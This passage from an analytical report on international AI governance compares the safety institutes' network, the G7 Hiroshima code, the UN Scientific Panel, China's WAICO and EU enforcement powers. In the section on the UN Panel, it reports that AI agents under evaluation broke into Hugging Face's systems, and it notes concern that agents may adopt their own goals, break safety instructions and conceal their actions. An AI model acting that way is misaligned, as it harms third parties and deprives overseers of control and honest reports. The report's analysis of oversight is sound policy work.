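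The members learned from one exercise to the next. In the second, human reviewers could see the automatic judge's verdict, which might have influenced them. Japan's team recommended hiding it, and Singapore did so in the third, five months later. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has since taken part in a smaller exercise with more realistic tasks, described in its *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

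### How far the institutes have adopted a common standard

By February 2026 the members had identified eight areas of agreement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members and the industry representatives they met did not agree on how flexible a template for reporting results should be. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare but may not suit every test.

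The guidance that followed in July is more detailed, but it is only for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically scored tests. It leaves out most of what is specific to testing agents, trying to break a model's safeguards, and studying whether AI makes people better at harmful tasks. These are some of the most important tests for safety and some of the hardest to standardise.

All ten members have at least endorsed this common approach. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources went slightly further by publishing the guidance on a government website, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), but this does not oblige anyone to use it. The EU has come closest to writing such practices into its own rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and valid, although the EU did not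 need the network's guidance to do this.

The institutes used common procedures in the joint exercises, but there is little public evidence of whether they use them when they test models on their own. Nobody checks this independently. The pilot came closest to a check because each institute could inspect the others' code, and it revealed a problem that Singapore might not have noticed by itself.

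The exercises also did not require any company to share an unreleased model. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the companies had agreed to give them access. An institute that depends on such access has a reason not to annoy the company, much as a resident coordinator has a reason to sign an agency's confirmation letter.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

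In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came from talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, and its 11 actions include finding and reducing risks before release, reporting incidents, protecting models from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The governments had no common way to tell whether companies took these actions, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025.

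The questionnaire has seven parts. Companies describe how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they publish about their models, who in the organisation is responsible for safety, how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and how their work benefits society. They answer mostly in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

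Twenty organisations reported in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller firms, but no Chinese developer. The OECD analysed these reports in September 2025 and found that practices varied a lot. Large technology companies generally published more technical information about their systems than others. Tools for labelling AI-generated content were still at an early stage in many organisations.

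Such an analysis can describe what companies say they do, but it is a poor way to rank them. Some of the 20 build the most advanced models, while others mainly build products on top of someone else's model, so they face different risks. Free-text answers also vary in detail, and a vague answer can look better than a specific one. Suppose one company writes that it "rigorously tests all major models", and another writes that outside experts spent 300 hours attacking its latest model and found 12 weaknesses, two of which remain. The second answer is far more useful, but a careless reader might think the first company is safer.

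It would help if the OECD asked more precise questions, such as how many hours outsiders spent testing each model, what they found, and whether the company had ever delayed a release because of those findings. But companies would still define an "hour" or a "weakness" in their own ways. Even the three institutes in the pilot, which used the same maths problems, needed to read each other's logs to understand a gap of a few percentage points, and the OECD has no such logs.

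The companies that reported have in effect endorsed the code, and many describe internal policies that match parts of it. Some of these policies existed before the questionnaire, so the code did not necessarily cause them. Readers mostly have to trust that the companies follow their policies. The UN's gender equality plan also relied on self-assessment, but its participants rated themselves against the same indicators, so their ratings could be compared. The Hiroshima reports do not yet allow that kind of comparison.

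Joining requires little, which probably helped attract 20 organisations in a few months. A company can gain some goodwill by reporting and loses little if it stays out. If the OECD began to verify answers or publish scores, the reports would be more useful, but the companies with the weakest practices would have the most reason to stop reporting.

### Fast progress by a small group

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that networks suit AI better than a central body because they can adapt quickly and, if one effort fails, others can continue. They compare this with the internet, which works without a central governing body. The institutes' record partly supports this argument. Their network ran three exercises in roughly its first eight months, changed its methods between them, and published common guidance 20 months after its launch.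 By comparison, eight governing bodies needed more than two years just to move from the interim radiation standards to the joint edition.

Treaties are not always that slow. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, negotiated a convention on AI in about two years, roughly as long as the network needed for its guidance. The convention sets out general principles rather than tests, so it is hard to compare with the guidance. The network's clearer advantage is that it can revise its guidance without parliaments ratifying the change, which matters for tests that may be out of date within a year.

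The comparison with the internet is less convincing because a company that ignores a safety test can still sell its model, whereas a computer that ignores the internet's protocols cannot connect. The institutes have made quick progress on common methods, which resemble internet protocols in that everyone gains from using the same ones. They have not tried to agree on which results should stop a release. Such an agreement would probably require at least one member to act against a company it wants to succeed.

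The network also depends on a few governments. Singapore and the UK did much of the organising in all three exercises, and the guidance builds on a draft by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the institute takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will continue to advocate for US interests. A government that joins for these reasons could leave if a common test made its companies look bad.

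A US departure would not necessarily end the joint tests, since the other members ran the third exercise without the United States on the list of participants. Its departure would do more damage to any attempt to test models before release, because many of the leading developers are American and the US institute has the closest ties to them.

Most states have no say in the network, whose ten members represent 35 of the UN's 193 states if every EU country is counted. No Latin American country belongs, and Kenya is the only African member. China is also absent, even though it has some of the leading developers, and its divide with the United States is growing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply and that larger groups have less in common. The network may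 therefore agree faster partly because it leaves out the countries that would disagree.

Being outside the network does a country less harm when the network develops testing methods than it would if the network set binding rules. Anyone can read the guidance, and the institutes' main testing software is free, so a country can benefit without joining. But outsiders have little influence over what the members test. The second and third exercises covered Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, which members' own staff could review, but not Spanish, Arabic or Portuguese, which hundreds of millions of people speak. Membership doesn't fully explain these gaps, since Spain and Portugal belong to the EU, which is a member, and Canada's institute found reviewers for Farsi and Telugu. The network could fill such gaps fairly cheaply by inviting reviewers from countries that have no institute.

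## Studies of the international AI institutions and the dispute over centralisation

The safety institutes' network is one of more than a hundred international institutions that deal with AI, and no single body has authority over all of them. Some people want a strong central agency, while others think that a loose set of institutions would work better or that a strong central agency is unlikely to be created.

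### Counting the institutions

Political scientists began mapping these institutions when there were far fewer. *Mapping global AI governance* (Schmitt, 2022) sorted them by who was driving them and whether they worked within existing organisations. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg later coded more than a hundred institutions. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), they found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

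Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* describes a mapping of this kind for 2015 to 2024, with four dimensions. Roughly, scale is how many institutions there are, diversity is how much they differ, density is how closely they overlap, and hierarchy is whether any of them stands above the others.

The weak division of labour is a problem for Gehring and Faude's theory, which predicts that competing institutions will specialise. Specialisation may not have had time to develop, since most of the field is only a few years old. Or a set of AI principles may take so little effort to write that no organisation has a reason to leave the subject to another. If so, specialisation should appear first in work that takes more effort, such as testing models.

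A count is also a poor measure of influence, because one law with fines attached may matter more than fifty declarations. A large number of institutions does not mean that most countries take part. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states are continuously active in the most important institutions.

### What fifteen founding texts can show

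Guey and colleagues coded far fewer cases but asked what each one stands for. They chose 15 prominent institutions and agreements from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of the global South, and Chinese-led initiatives. For each they scored the emphasis on a principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

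The index can run from −2 to +3. Two other scores measure breadth of membership, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state, and formalisation, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are eight of the 15 cases:

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
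| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Safety institutes' network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima code | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would fill a gap, because no established global body combines open membership with an agenda centred on sovereignty and development. They see a second pole forming in AI governance. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases centred on development, so the gap does seem to exist.

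WAICO's position is less unusual than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and scores +1.0, halfway between zero and WAICO's +2.0, so whether it shares WAICO's position depends on the cutoff.

The index is also hard to use for judging attitudes to safety. A text that fully stressed all five principles would score 3 − 2 = +1, while one that mentioned none of them would score 0. WAICO could have reached +2.0 by stressing safety and ignoring rights (3 − 1 = 2), or by ignoring both safety and rights and giving less weight to one of the other principles. China's action plan of July 2025 does list "safety and controllability" among its principles. The total score therefore cannot show whether WAICO's members would accept a safety test. The individual scores would be more useful, and Guey and colleagues have released their data.

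A more basic limit of coding founding texts is that they record intentions. Nobody could have told from the founding texts of the Codex food commission how much force the WTO would later give its standards. Nor can anyone tell from a founding text who will pay, which members will turn up, or whether anyone will follow the rules. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that stated intentions may differ from what WAICO becomes, and that they did not formally test whether other coders would give the same scores.

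### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI. The panel has 40 experts from all regions. Under the resolution, it is to assess existing research in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes findings in seven areas, including the economy and child safety. The Panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

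The Panel can also report on events sooner than an annual report would allow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents a brief on the incident, which the Panel released on 21 September. The Panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

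The Panel could give rival agencies a body of science that belongs to none of them, as the UN's radiation committee did for radiation standards. Judging by Bengio's statement, it is far from giving them a known danger threshold like the one groups needed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

Governments also have to trust the Panel. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. That balance could become difficult to keep if the Panel's next brief concerns a company whose home government wants to protect it.

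The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a second meeting is planned for New York in 2027. It cannot impose rules. Its main advantage is that governments outside the safety institutes' network can take part, so it would be a good place to find out which of them might use the network's tests.

### China's new organisation

WAICO has developed quickly since Guey and colleagues coded it. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories and reports that the UN Secretary-General attended. Brunei, Togo, Vietnam and other countries signed later that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign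 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Cao and Sun (2026), also writing for Xinhua, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The spokesperson expected WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the global South.

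The agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus or, if it cannot reach consensus, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Once all 38 founders have ratified, a quorum will be 26, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. A minority of the members could therefore adopt a common standard, which is easier than getting consent from eight separate governing bodies. Members that stayed away or lost the vote might not feel much obligation to follow it.

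These rules also change WAICO's place in the mapping study. A charter, a secretariat and voting rules would raise its formalisation score from 1 to at least 3, though some of these exist only on paper so far. If WAICO also gains a defined membership or a budget, it will be the first body open to all states to score above 3. The apparent link between open membership and weak organisation rests on so few cases that a change in one body's score can weaken it.

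Guey and colleagues made three testable predictions. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, and the published names fit this fairly well. They expected it to set no test of political values for members, and its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, which nearly every state has already accepted. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020 on shared democratic values. But Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists two Partnership members, Brazil and Serbia, among WAICO's founders. This overlap is small, but the two countries could carry a testing method from one group to the other.

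WAICO might not write safety standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to set the rules for using AI, while Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to act mainly as a caucus in which developing countries prepare common positions. Offers of training and computing power would give those countries a reason to join, whatever they think of its rules. WAICO could later make safety tests a condition of that help, much as the IAEA requires projects it assists to meet radiation standards.

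### A regional authority with fines

Unlike the UN bodies and WAICO, the European Commission can penalise AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

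The EU's 27 governments gave the Commission these powers through ordinary legislation, so they do have a central authority on this subject. Outside the EU, the law works through access to the EU market. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford to discuss two conditions that help EU rules spread abroad. One is that producers cannot easily move their business away from the EU. The other is that they find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

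AI companies meet the first condition reasonably well, since they cannot move European customers elsewhere. Whether they meet the second depends on the rule. A company that has tested a model for dangerous abilities to sell it in Europe already has the results for every other country. But if the Commission restricts the model, the company can keep selling it in the United States and India. EU law is therefore more likely to spread testing than limits on release.

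The law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can act on an accident of this kind. The Commission has also had its powers for only four months, and no one can yet judge how it will use them against a large company.

### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets out the arguments for and against a central institution, using the history of governance in trade, the environment and other fields.

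The best argument for centralisation is that a central body can stop institutions from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The climate treaties had no authority to stop this, and governments took decades to agree on a correction. An AI body devoted to development might similarly help countries install a model that a safety body had advised against. The World Trade Organization shows how much influence a central institution can have, since negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

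A single institution would also require fewer staff to follow. A small country may have three officials who understand AI, and they cannot attend every meeting in Geneva, Paris, Shanghai and Seoul.

Cihon and colleagues object that central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts of 26 per cent in eight months, but the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. A negotiation on AI that took as long would end in 2034 if it started today. The 1986 round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries was not the only reason it took longer.

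A badly designed body might be worse than none. Companies would have a single place to lobby, and governments could use its existence as an excuse not to create anything better. The body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

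Cihon and colleagues take neither side. They recommend watching whether the existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate, or fill gaps. The record since then is mixed. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident filled a gap within months, but the mapping studies found little division of labour, and WAICO is one more body with a very broad remit.

The World Trade Organization grew out of decades of looser trade agreements and had the support of the United States. Central authority may come after governments have learned to cooperate, in which case creating an agency early would not produce the cooperation it needs.

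### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal for a central body came from three founders of the AI company OpenAI. In spring 2023 they called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The founders wanted an authority that could inspect the most advanced systems and test whether they met safety standards.

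This proposal is strongest for dangers that a single developer could cause, because no developer can rely on the others' restraint unless someone can verify it. A voluntary forum has no right to enter a data centre, and a developer has a strong incentive to show visitors only what it wants them to see.

Critics usually reply that the IAEA has less power than the comparison implies. Its inspections rest on treaties that states chose to sign, and the five officially recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections that other states do. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States and China would probably demand the same exemption for AI, and most of the developers whose models inspectors would want to examine are based there. A trained model is also a file, so it can be copied, whereas uranium cannot.

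The reply is right about compulsion but less convincing about information. Even inspections that require consent can reassure states that want to comply but fear being the only ones to do so. This would help a lot if the main obstacle is that states cannot be sure others will comply. The large data centres used to train advanced models are also fairly hard to hide. But an agency cannot make Washington and Beijing consent, and without their consent the inspectors would have little of importance to inspect.

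### The case for a network

In their March 2024 Carnegie paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predicted that the world would get a regime complex instead of a single institution. So far they have been right. Governments have since created the Panel, the Dialogue, WAICO and the safety institutes' network, and placed none of them above the others. The accuracy of the prediction does not show that this arrangement works well.

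Kerry and colleagues at Brookings go further and defend networks. They argue that when one effort fails, others can continue, which is persuasive for developing tests. Suppose ten institutes independently try to develop a good test for a dangerous ability, and each has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent, and the others can then copy its test. A single agency as capable as one of these institutes would fail half the time.

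Having many institutions is an advantage when only one has to succeed, but a limit on dangerous AI can fail if a single country does not enforce it. If ten countries must each enforce a limit, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent. A central agency that still relied on ten governments to act would not remove this weakness, but it might notice a failure sooner.

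*High vs. Low AGI (2025)* raises a different objection, that rival strategic programmes, such as those of NATO and China, are opposed security systems with no shared problem to govern. It accepts that a regime complex describes the governance of commercial AI fairly well, with its standards bodies, company ethics boards and EU law. The objection seems too absolute, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons while preparing to use them against each other. But it is a fair warning to both sides of the dispute, since neither a network of testing institutes nor a new UN agency is likely to gain access to a military laboratory.

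### Which standards need a central authority

Whether a standard calls for centralisation depends on whether adopting it involves a choice between rival standards, an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma, as distinguished earlier. Participants in this dispute often treat AI safety as one problem.

| Standard | Main obstacle | What would probably be enough | Where it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
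| A format for incident reports or test results | Bodies prefer their own version | Agreement on one version, or a way to convert between them | Safety institutes' network, EU |
| Recognition of one another's tests | Too few others take part | A group that starts together | Safety institutes' network |
| An incident database open only to contributors | Too few others take part | A group large enough to make the data useful | OECD or a group of regulators |
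| Containment of AI agents during testing | Much of the harm falls on others | Inspection and penalties | National governments, EU |
| Limits on developing dangerous models | One defector can undo the benefit | Verification and penalties that cover every leading developer | United States and China |

A common format for incident reports needs very little authority. The EU already requires providers of the most powerful models it regulates to report serious incidents, which means many large companies will fill in its forms anyway. Other governments could save effort by accepting the same fields. WAICO's members may not want to use a European form, but it is much easier for engineers to write a conversion table between two formats than for diplomats to agree on which is better. The conversion only works if both forms record the same facts.

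A regulator that accepts foreign test results gives up some control, and its own companies benefit only if other regulators accept its results in return. Five regulators could start accepting one another's results on the same day, as the five agencies did in the earlier example. They could do this without China, the United States or a treaty, but they would need to check one another's work often enough to catch errors like those in the institutes' joint tests.

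Containment is harder because the company that pays for it does not get most of the benefit. Suppose better containment of agents would cost a developer €10 million a year and prevent an expected €30 million of damage, of which only €6 million would fall on the developer. The developer would save €4 million by doing without it, while everyone else would lose €24 million. Sharing best practice would not change that calculation, but a government could, by making the developer pay for all the damage or fining it. This does not require a world authority if the developer has offices, staff and customers in a country that is willing to act.

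Penalties also have to be large enough. If a company with a turnover of €50 billion would lose €2 billion by delaying a model to make it safer, the maximum EU fine of €1.5 billion would not be enough to deter it from skipping the delay on financial grounds alone. The power to keep the model off the European market could deter it if the company earns more than €2 billion there. Neither penalty would have much effect on a developer with no European customers.

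The case for central authority is strongest for limits on developing dangerous models, but that is also where it is least likely to be established. An agreement between the United States and China, with inspections both sides trusted, would cover more of the danger than a treaty among the 191 other UN members. The agreement might last longer if other countries that could host a large AI developer joined later, because a company that disliked the limits could otherwise move there.
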